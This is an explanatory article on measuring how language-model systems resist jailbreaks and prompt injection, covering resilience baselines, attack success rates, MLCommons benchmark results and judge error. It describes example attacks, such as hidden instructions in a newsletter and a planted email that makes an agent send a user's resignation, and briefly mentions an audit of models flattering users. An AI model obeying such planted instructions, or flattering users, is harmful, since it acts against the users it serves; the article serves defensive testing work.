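# Resilience baselines and repeated hardening of language-model systems against adversarial inputs

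## What a resilience baseline is and how the test cycle works

Adversarial testing of a language-model system means attacking it, counting how often the attacks work, and using the count to decide what to change. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Before offering a model to the public, companies usually add written instructions, connect tools such as a search engine or a mailbox, and install filters to check its input and output. The system under test is the model with all these additions and its settings, at one recorded version. Its resilience baseline is its measured behaviour under a stated set of attacks before anyone changes its defences. Developers need this baseline to tell whether a change, such as a new filter, had any effect.

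Imagine an email assistant for a small firm. It reads the inbox, summarises threads, drafts replies, and sends or forwards messages when a user asks. Its developer has given it instructions, which users do not see, to handle only the firm's correspondence and to keep its language polite.

### Why a system can fail on hostile input

The model inside the assistant receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of incoming emails as one continuous run of text. David C compares this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a database command into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that never lets them count as a command. A language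 model has no such separation, because it uses all the text it receives to predict the next token (the unit of text it works in). Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight. Both make failure less likely, but David C doubts that developers will ever fully eliminate the vulnerability. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many attacks to the same missing separation.

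Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but only on a limited range of examples. Some attacks exploit what NIST calls mismatched generalization, in which the model can handle an input that its safety training did not cover, such as a request in a language that rarely appears in the safety examples. Others exploit competing objectives. Because training also rewards the model for following instructions, an attacker can word a harmful request so that refusing it conflicts with following instructions.

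A jailbreak is user input meant to make a system produce what its safeguards should prevent. A user of the email assistant who requests a rude limerick about a colleague by presenting it as a character's line in a play is attempting a jailbreak. In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the developer's instructions. For example, the user says that the correspondence-only rule has lapsed and asks for a pancake recipe. An indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the system reads. A supplier's newsletter might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "marmalade", written in white text on a white background where the user who asked for the summary doesn't see it.

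The labels "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection in which a user tries to get around safety rules, while NIST files jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks". For measurement, who the attacker is matters more than the label. The person typing the limerick request is the attacker, but the person who receives the newsletter is the victim, and the harm can be much greater than in the newsletter example once the assistant can send mail. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks a browser agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent comes across a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

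### What a baseline has to fix

"The email assistant has an attack success rate of 30%" is not yet a measurement of anything. Its testers would have to write down something like this first:

| Part of the baseline | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Model release, developer's instructions, tools, filter version, settings |
| What the attacker controls | The text of emails to the firm, nothing else |
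| What the attacker knows | That the firm uses an assistant, but not its instructions |
| Budget | One attempt per case |
| Success | The assistant acts on the planted instruction; merely mentioning it in a summary does not count |
| Judge | A script that inspects the mailbox, plus a person who reads the summaries |
| Legitimate tasks | The same requests on the same emails, without the planted text |

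The entry on control follows NIST's distinction between attackers who can query a system, those who can alter the documents or webpages it reads, and those who can change the model or its training data. Attackers' knowledge varies separately, from full access to the model's internals to almost nothing. An assistant that resists attacks from strangers who send it email may do much worse against an employee who can question it all day.

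The budget can affect which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreak methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. One rephrases the request over several rounds, and the other wraps it in nested fiction. When the rephrasing method had up to 25 responses and the fiction method had one, rephrasing won by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, fiction won by 66% to 16%. The second set-up also reduced how many separate searches the rephrasing method could run, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal. This is a reason to record both the size of the budget and how an attacker may spend it.

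The definition of success can matter even more. In the same study, one attack translated harmful requests into languages with little training data. Counting every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave 144 successes in 150 cases. When a second model scored whether the response was specific and convincing, the count fell to 4. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses reviewed only translated the request back into English.

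In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers settle these matters in a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, the range of harmful goals under test, and the conditions, including the attacker's resources and information. They distinguish the criteria from the judge, which only approximates them and makes mistakes. They also observe that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, which other researchers increasingly question. An email assistant that refused everything would score perfectly on such a test but be useless to the firm, so the table ends with legitimate tasks.

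Those tasks have to match the attacks. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in data the agent encounters. The January 2025 tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used this framework. CAISI reports how often agents completed the malicious task but not how often they completed the legitimate one, so its results cannot show how much any resistance to the attacks reduced useful work.

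### Counting successes

Suppose testers send ten different planted emails, 20 times each, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeed. Those 12 successes come from four of the emails. The attack success rate per attempt is 12/200, or 6%. The rate per case, meaning the share of emails that succeed at least once, is 4/10, or 40%. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives "the attack success rate" without the unit is ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates usually count the attacker's goals rather than individual attacks, despite the name.

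The two rates are connected. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

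The formula holds only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. They are not independent if the attacker learns from each failed attempt, and they are not equally likely to succeed if some cases are harder than others, which in practice is nearly always true. If ten cases each have a 10% chance of failing on any attempt, about 65% of them will fail at least once within ten attempts. If one case always fails and the other nine never do, the rate per attempt is still 10%, but the rate within ten attempts is also 10%, and further attempts don't raise it.

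CAISI's data fall between these extremes. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. Putting 57% into the formula would have predicted nearly 100%. Applying the formula to an average p never gives a lower figure than applying it to each case and averaging the results, because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises. Testers should therefore estimate p separately for each case, or run the k attempts and count.

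Running all k attempts on every case takes a lot of compute when k is large. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead models the spread of p across cases with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Under this model, the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that p is very close to zero for many cases, so the success rate climbs slowly. Using 100 attempts per case, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a naive baseline. The model assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts.

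Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text of a request did worse than another method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Testers who measured the baseline at one attempt would have misidentified the main danger to a system that anyone can attack repeatedly.

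Repeating a harmful request can produce what looks like a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. Their stricter judge found no harmful answers when the model responded once to each request, but when it responded 100 times to each, the judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure nearer 42%. A jailbreak that gets 100 tries should therefore be compared with the plain request given the same number of tries.

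### The cycle, step by step

The email assistant's testers first measure a baseline. They freeze the assistant's version and assemble 200 cases, each pairing a user's request with an email that contains a planted instruction. Without the planted text, the assistant completes 190 of the 200 requests (95%). With it, the assistant follows the planted instruction in 60 cases (30%). The testers then try other attacks to find weaknesses that the prepared cases miss, and add what they find to the collection.

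The next step is to diagnose the failures, and an average helps little with that. CAISI's 57% average covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious script, with very different success rates and consequences. The testers here sort their 60 failures by outcome. In 30 of them the assistant sent a message to an address the user had never mentioned, and in the other 30 it wrote a false summary or deleted something.

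Developers can change the model itself or the safeguards around it. OpenAI does both for its browser agent. When its automated attacker finds a new class of successful attack, the company trains the model against it and uses the record of the attack to adjust monitoring, instructions and other safeguards. David C puts more faith in ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. The email team builds two candidate versions. One blocks the assistant from sending to any address that is neither in the firm's contacts nor named by the user. The other makes it decline every email with a link or an attachment, which is half of all the emails, including ones with no planted text.

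The retest begins with the old attacks, and both versions cut the successes from 60 to 30. The team then tests the sending rule with 50 new emails that ask for a reply to a compromised account in the firm's own contacts, and 20 of them work. Retesting with only the old attacks would have missed this weakness. CAISI found a much larger difference between existing and new attacks when it tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. On tasks that red-teamers had not used to develop their attacks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one they developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

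The legitimate tasks separate the two candidates:

| Version | Old attacks that succeed | Success among attack emails it still handles | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Declines links and attachments | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Restricts sending | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 186 of 200 (93%) |

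Both changes halve the attack success rate. The version that declines links and attachments does so because it opens half as many emails, and a planted instruction succeeds exactly as often as before on the emails it still opens. The sending rule prevents the system from completing four tasks, in which a user asked for a reply to "the new accountant" and the address appeared only in the email itself.

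The team releases a version only if it passes a gate, a rule set before the team saw any results. Suppose the gate requires the system to complete at least 90% of legitimate tasks and allows at most 10% of old attacks and 10% of new attacks to succeed. Neither version passes. The sending rule is worth keeping, but the team diagnoses the remaining failures and releases the system only when a later version passes.

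After testing, the team monitors the live system. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and failed tool calls can reveal their early attempts. For the email assistant, the sign might be a run of blocked messages to unknown addresses. The team adds attacks that succeed on the live system to the regression suite, the saved cases it reruns on every new version. Goel and colleagues would also require a new evaluation after any model update, change in what people use the system for, or new class of attack.

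The team will probably need this whole process. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Attack success rates differed sharply between models, but participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

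## MLCommons: measuring safety before and under attack

The email assistant's testers wrote their own cases, so another firm can't compare its results with their 30%. A shared benchmark solves this by giving every system the same test. In October 2025, the nonprofit MLCommons released version 0.5 of a draft jailbreak benchmark. It measures how often a system responds safely to hazardous prompts, then applies known jailbreaks to the same prompts and measures again.

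Goel and colleagues, who describe the draft, wanted to check that the method worked before ranking any products. So they tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and did not say which model got which score.

### From 1,200 prompts to a resilience gap

The draft builds on AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark, and takes 1,200 prompts from its public practice set. They cover twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice. These prompts are "ordinary" only in the sense that they contain no jailbreak. Each one still invites a harmful response. The test then runs as follows:

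1. The testers send each prompt to the system unchanged and store the response.
2. A judge, here a language model with written grading instructions, reads the prompt and the response and labels the response violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating responses is the safe rate.
3. A program rewrites every prompt once with every attack tactic, such as role play, misdirection or translation into another language.
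4. The testers send the rewritten prompts to the system. The same judge labels each response, again with the original prompt beside it.
5. The testers subtract the safe rate under attack from the safe rate on ordinary prompts. The difference is the resilience gap.

A system with a safe rate of 80% on ordinary prompts and 60% under attack has a resilience gap of 20 percentage points. The published results list tactics numbered up to at least 19, so each system faced more than 20,000 rewritten prompts.

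The attack suite is fixed. Goel and colleagues took its tactics from published research and left out attacks that automatically search for a weakness in a particular model. They don't publish the tactics, because that could help attackers and undermine the benchmark, but they describe them privately to the owners of the tested systems. But the 1,200 original prompts are public, so a developer could train on them and raise the baseline without making the system much harder to jailbreak. MLCommons plans to use hidden prompts in version 1.0.

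### Grades relative to a reference system

Each system also gets two grades, one for each run. Each grade depends on how the system's rate of violating responses compares with that of a reference system, a small open-weight model that performs well on general tasks. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the results page for the text version, imply that the reference system gave violating responses about 15.4% of the time.

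| Grade | Violating responses compared with the reference | Violating responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed target, whatever the reference does | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times as many | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | At least three times as many | 46.3% or more |

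The same cut-offs apply to both runs, so a system graded Good under attack is roughly as safe as the reference system was without any attack. The bands are wide enough that a system whose violating responses rise from 8% to 23% is still graded Good, although a rise from 23% to 24% lowers the grade to Fair. The grade is easier to read than the gap, but the underlying rates are more useful for judging whether a new filter helped.

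### What happened to the 39 models

Under attack, the mean safe rate across 39 text models fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, so the share of violating responses roughly doubled. Twenty-nine models dropped one grade and six dropped two. The other four kept their grades, although their safe rates also fell. None of the three models graded Very Good on ordinary prompts kept that grade.

These averages come from a convenience sample. Goel and colleagues started from the top 100 open models in a public ranking and skipped any that needed extra engineering work to run.

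The gap also varied by hazard, as four of the twelve categories show (small differences in the last digit come from rounding):

| Hazard | Safe rate, ordinary prompts | Safe rate under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 25.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 23.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
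| All twelve hazards | 79.9% | 60.1% | 19.8 |

Sexual content has the smallest gap between safe rates before and under attack of all twelve hazards, but it also has the lowest safe rate under attack. The models already gave so many violating responses to ordinary prompts that there were fewer safe responses for the attacks to change. A small gap can therefore mean either that a system resists attacks or that it was unsafe to begin with.

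### How the choice of tactics shapes the score

The safe rate under attack is an average that weights every tactic equally, though their effects varied widely. Two tactics greatly reduced safe rates across the models, while one barely reduced them. Effects also varied by model. All but one of the tactics cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points, yet all but one also made at least one model's responses safer. Goel and colleagues suggest that an attack can confuse a system so much that it fails to produce anything harmful. In a smaller trial with five models that accept images, one tactic worked every time against one model and never against another.

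Suppose a system has a safe rate of 80% on ordinary prompts. Two attack tactics cut this to 20%, and eight others have no effect. The average safe rate under attack is 68%, so the resilience gap is 12 points. If the benchmark's designers add ten more tactics that don't work, the average rises to 74% and the gap shrinks to 6 points, though the system is as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows which two tactics work will use one of them, which makes the gap 60 points.

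Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tactics is critical to the results and that the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. They have a separate label for every combination of prompt and tactic, so they could address that concern more closely by counting the prompts for which at least one tactic produced a violating response, much as testers count success within k attempts. Apart from the judge's mistakes, adding a useless tactic could never lower this count.

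Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If an attack turns 30 of 100 responses from safe to violating and another 10 from violating to safe, the gap is 20 points, the same as if 20 responses had become violating and none had become safe. The benchmark therefore tracks both kinds of change. A developer fixing the system needs to look at all 30 new failures.

### How far judge error could move the gap

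The older AILuminate judge, a group of several models, could not process some of the longer attack prompts and was designed for a setting where most responses are safe. To choose a new judge, Goel and colleagues used all the attack tactics to alter 921 items with known correct labels, then compared five candidates on them. The judge they chose marked 17.1% of violating responses as safe and 29.7% of safe responses as violating. The alternatives made more errors of one kind or the other. One marked only 1.3% of safe responses as violating but 84.8% of violating responses as safe, and another marked only 11.4% of violating responses as safe but 75.9% of safe responses as violating.

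To see what such errors do to a score, let p be the true safe rate. The calculation assumes that both error rates are conditional on the true class, so that 17.1% is a share of the truly violating responses and 29.7% is a share of the truly safe ones. If these rates held for every response, the judge would pass 70.3% of the safe responses and 17.1% of the rest:

observed safe rate = 0.703p + 0.171(1 − p) = 0.171 + 0.532p.

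A system that never gave a violating response would then have an observed safe rate of 70.3% and a grade of Fair. But the 39 models averaged 79.89% on ordinary prompts. Putting that into the formula gives p = (0.7989 − 0.171)/0.532, or 118%, which is impossible, so the calibration rates cannot hold for the baseline responses. This isn't very surprising, because the calibration items included attacks and the baseline prompts didn't. If the judge is more likely to pass a safe response than a violating one, it failed at most about 20% of the safe baseline responses.

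Under attack, the observed safe rate of 60.07% corresponds by the formula to a true safe rate of 80.8%, which is at least possible. But the judge's error rates still can't hold for every model. Of the three models graded Very Good at baseline, one fell to Fair and the other two fell to Good. A grade of Good requires fewer than 23.1% violating responses, yet a judge that wrongly marks 29.7% of safe responses as violating would report at least 29.7% for any system. Its error rate must have been lower for the two models graded Good.

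It might seem that using the same judge for both runs makes its errors cancel out. They would not cancel even if the error rates were identical in both runs, because the observed gap would then be only 0.532 times the true one. When the error rates differ between the runs, the observed gap can be too large or too small. The next table takes 80.8% as the true safe rate under attack and varies only the judge's errors on ordinary prompts:

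| Judge's errors on ordinary prompts | True baseline safe rate | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | −0.9 points |
| Passes 5.5% of violating responses, fails 9.0% of safe ones | 87.0% | 6.2 points |
| Passes 17.1% of violating responses, fails 20.1% of safe ones | 100% | 19.2 points |

The middle row uses the error rates that Goel and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts in the image trial, where the same judge model had different instructions. The rows show that a judge that makes more mistakes on attacked responses could account for much of the published 19.81-point gap, but none of them is an estimate of the true gap. The true gap could also be larger than the published one if the judge missed more violating responses under attack than it did in calibration.

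Goel and colleagues argue that the judge is stable enough for the grades to be meaningful because it also scored the reference system. That helps if the judge makes similar mistakes on every system, but the two models that fell from Very Good to Good suggest that it doesn't. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but not fix this problem. MLCommons describes the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Jailbreaks very likely made many of these models less safe, but the benchmark can't yet measure by how much.

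### Turning the gap into management rules

A benchmark result has little effect unless somebody is required to act on it. Goel and colleagues link their benchmark results to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI systems. Under the standard, an organisation plans its controls, operates them, checks the results and corrects problems.

During planning, the organisation sets the largest resilience gap it will accept for each hazard before a release. It uses the measured gaps to assess its risks and choose defences, such as filters or human review, and records these choices and the reasons for them in a Statement of Applicability. Once the system is running, the organisation repeats the test after events such as a model update. It also sets thresholds at which a worse result leads to a new risk assessment or a rollback to an earlier version. If a gap exceeds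 its limit, the organisation takes corrective action and repeats the test to see whether the action worked.

Suppose the email firm allows a gap of up to 10 points for privacy and sets its rollback threshold at 15. A candidate version with a gap of 14 can't be released until the team improves its defences. If a later update pushes the live system's gap to 18, the team restores the previous version before investigating. These numbers are invented, as Goel and colleagues leave the limits to each organisation.

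They also list the records that an auditor should be able to inspect:

- the benchmark version, with the judge's settings, the scoring method and the grade cut-offs
- the hardware and software used for the test
- a log of prompts, responses, times, model versions and attack settings, with digital fingerprints that reveal later changes
- the safe rates and gaps for each hazard
- the updated risk assessment, the chosen defences and the minutes of the management meeting that reviewed them

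These records matter because a gap can shrink for reasons unrelated to the system. If the firm's privacy gap falls from 14 to 9 points in the month someone replaced the judge, an auditor needs the log to find out which change caused the drop. The firm can also run the new judge on the old system's stored responses, so that the same judge scores both systems.

A limit on only the gap between safe rates before and under attack would be a poor rule. With a limit of 10 points, the average results for the 39 models would pass on sexual content, where the models were least safe under attack, and fail on hate, where they were considerably safer. Setting a minimum safe rate under attack would fix this. A system that refused everything would still pass, so the organisation also has to measure false refusals separately. Goel and colleagues list other benchmarks that measure these.

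### What version 0.7 changed

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026), version 0.7 of MLCommons' jailbreak work, set out a new way to choose and classify the attacks. In version 0.5, the attack labels had been largely descriptive or ad hoc, which made it hard to say which kinds of attack a model resisted. It was also hard to tell whether a better score came from a better model or from a different set of attacks.

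The new classification sorts attacks by how they manipulate the prompt, whatever harm they aim at. It has four main families:

- **Perturbation** changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- **Encoding abuse** changes how the text is represented, for instance by putting it into a code.
- **Overt carriers** openly tell the system to drop its rules or to play a character who has none.
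- **Composition and ordering** relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, as when harmless context surrounds a harmful request.

Each family divides into narrower categories, and every attack prompt must belong to exactly one of the narrowest. Testers can sample these categories evenly and report a result for each. When a new kind of attack appears, they add a category without moving any old prompts. If a future version of the benchmark contains many more role-play attacks, its average may shift, but testers can still compare its results for encoding attacks with earlier ones. To keep the benchmark manageable, Maple and colleagues would report results only for a representative first tier of attacks and leave the others to research.

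The strict sorting leaves out prompts that combine several techniques when no single technique dominates, although real attackers can use such prompts. The stated scope also excludes attacks that switch languages, which version 0.5 included. Even with an unchanged system and a perfect judge, the gap measured with the new method could differ from the gap measured with the old one.

MLCommons released version 0.7 without scores and wrote in its announcement, "This is not a Benchmark release". This was mainly because Maple and colleagues had not yet analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack, and they thought that publishing comparisons between systems without this analysis could mislead people. For example, a judge that mislabels 10% of responses to role-play attacks and 50% of responses to encoded ones has an average error of 30% on an equal mix, which matches neither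 error rate. A model that is weak against encoded attacks could then look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the judge more often mislabels unsafe responses as safe or safe ones as unsafe.

MLCommons wants the next benchmark to report how reliable the judge is on each family of attacks and to state how attacks are sampled. It also wants the benchmark to cover the four families broadly, use attack-generating code that others can audit, and produce results that other organisations can reproduce.

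Both versions test only single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and the conversation ends. Multi-turn attacks can produce a different safety ranking, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports for 15 closed models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate in single-turn tests but the lowest of all 15 in multi-turn tests, at about 8%.

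MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge and a public ranking of named systems. In June 2026, it still listed the version 0.5 draft as the current version.

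## When two attack success rates can be compared

The email team can compare its two candidate versions because it attacks both with the same emails the same number of times and uses the same judge for both. Published attack success rates often come from tests that differ in all these respects, so a developer who reads that one attack succeeds 65% of the time and another 40% can't tell from the numbers alone which is more dangerous.

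Chouldechova and colleagues treat each attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under the testers' threat model. They argue that two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and each rate validly measures its probability. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would be comparing different quantities, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix that.

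### Rates that count different things

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established method called GCG succeeded on 31%. GCG adds a string of characters to a request and revises the string over 500 steps, after which Huang and colleagues took one response per request. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks each token. They generated eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

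The 89% is therefore roughly the rate of success within 392 attempts, while the 31% is the rate for a single attempt. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings it produced.

They also reran part of the experiment to test whether the settings mattered. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting. With 49 responses per request, it rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough when the attacker can try 49 times.

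Extra attempts may also explain much of the success of more elaborate jailbreaks. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 methods with about 50 attempts each. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 88%, while the unaltered requests had a rate of 31% with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unaltered requests 50 times with very random sampling, the rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the remaining five-point gap shows little, but the original 57-point gap overstates what the jailbreak added.

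Even success rates with the same label can be calculated differently. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works. Jiahao Yu and colleagues, who built the jailbreak tool GPTFuzzer, use it for the success rate of the single variant that works on the most requests. Suppose an attack has five variants, each works on two of ten requests, and no two work on the same request. The "Top-1" rate is 100% by Chu's definition and 20% by Yu's. If testers pick the best variant using the same requests they report results on, its reported rate will also tend to be higher than the rate it would achieve on new requests.

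Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness. If a system fails more often on adult content than on crime, the adult-content requests may just have been harder to handle safely. The comparison would make sense if testers had sampled both sets from real user requests. Otherwise they need a way to match the sets' difficulty, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that current practice offers none. The same doubt applies to the differences between hazards in the MLCommons results.

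### Prompts, judges and set-ups that distort the measurement

Two tests can be designed to measure the same quantity and still measure it badly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, and models complied with up to 94% of the prompts in some categories without any jailbreak. But one of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign material, and a model can answer yes without writing any. These prompts therefore can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time in this category despite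 OpenAI's ban on political activities.

Judge errors can also make equal success rates look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the observed rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. Testers therefore need more than the judge's overall accuracy. As with the MLCommons judge, they need both error rates, measured separately for each system.

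Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels to show that automated judges' accuracy depends on both the attack and the model.

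Repeated attempts make the judge's false alarms more serious. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 392. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking by hand the successes of attacks that use many attempts, and about 100 responses for any new attack or defence. In its comparison of two common judges on more than five million responses, the measured success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks.

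Beyer and colleagues also show that attack success rates depend heavily on technical details that papers often omit. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B several times, changing only details such as the hidden formatting around messages, the characters the attack could use and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they removed the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's request). Differences like these could account for an entire ten-point gap between the rates reported in two papers.

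Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating exactly the same test is not always the safest choice. If a developer has trained the new version of a model on the test's prompts, the same test no longer measures the same thing. A test of toxic language for Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both versions apply the same definition of toxicity.

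### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a real change if the test is too small. Suppose an update raises the success rate of attacks on the email assistant from 2% to 4%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none.

With n independent cases for each version, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

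√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)/n] = √(0.058/n).

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. The true difference is 0.02, so

n = 2.80² × 0.058/0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The team needs about 1,140 independent cases per version. With its 200 cases, it would detect the rise only about one time in five. It would need only about 120 per version to detect a fall from 30% to 15%. Beyer and colleagues want larger test sets but accept that small ones can be enough when the effect is large, and that they let researchers with little money try out ideas. But small sets leave wide margins of error. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Testing both versions on the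 same cases can reduce the number needed if the analysis compares the results case by case.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) did a similar calculation to check whether each of eight public test suites could detect a fall in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, has 23% power. SafetyBench, the largest suite, has 2,100 items and 59% power. If the starting rate is 8%, four of the eight suites are large enough to detect a fall to 4%.

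Kaur assumed the rates of harm, so only the size of each suite varies in this calculation. Not all the suites measure resistance to attacks. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the XSTest prompts in the calculation are safe ones that measure false refusals. The results show how much a test of a given size could detect but don't rank the suites by quality.

### Why repeated attempts are not new cases

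The email team might try to reach 1,140 by sending 57 planted emails 20 times each. But if an email works once, it is more likely to work again, so the 20 attempts tell the team less than 20 different emails would. Statisticians describe this with the correlation ρ between attempts on the same case. It is 0 if attempts on one email are no more alike than attempts on different emails, and 1 if every attempt on an email has the same result. With m attempts per case, the effective number of independent cases is roughly

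total attempts/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The 1,140 attempts count as 57 cases if ρ is 1 and about 240 if ρ is 0.2. Each additional attempt per email adds less, because an email can never count as more than 1/ρ cases, which is five when ρ is 0.2.

This correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but it reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716 responses. The audit's margins of error treat all responses as independent, so they are about 2.3 times too narrow.

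Different prompts can also resemble each other, because test designers often write many from one template. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found such dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. Asking one judge repeatedly doesn't help much either. In tests for *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

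Repeated attempts are still useful for measuring each case accurately. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority result of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, so testing each prompt once would have misclassified about one in 13. The analysis has to keep the attempts on each case together. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents that use tools, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random, with all the actions in each. It also does not pool attack success rates from benchmarks that define success differently.

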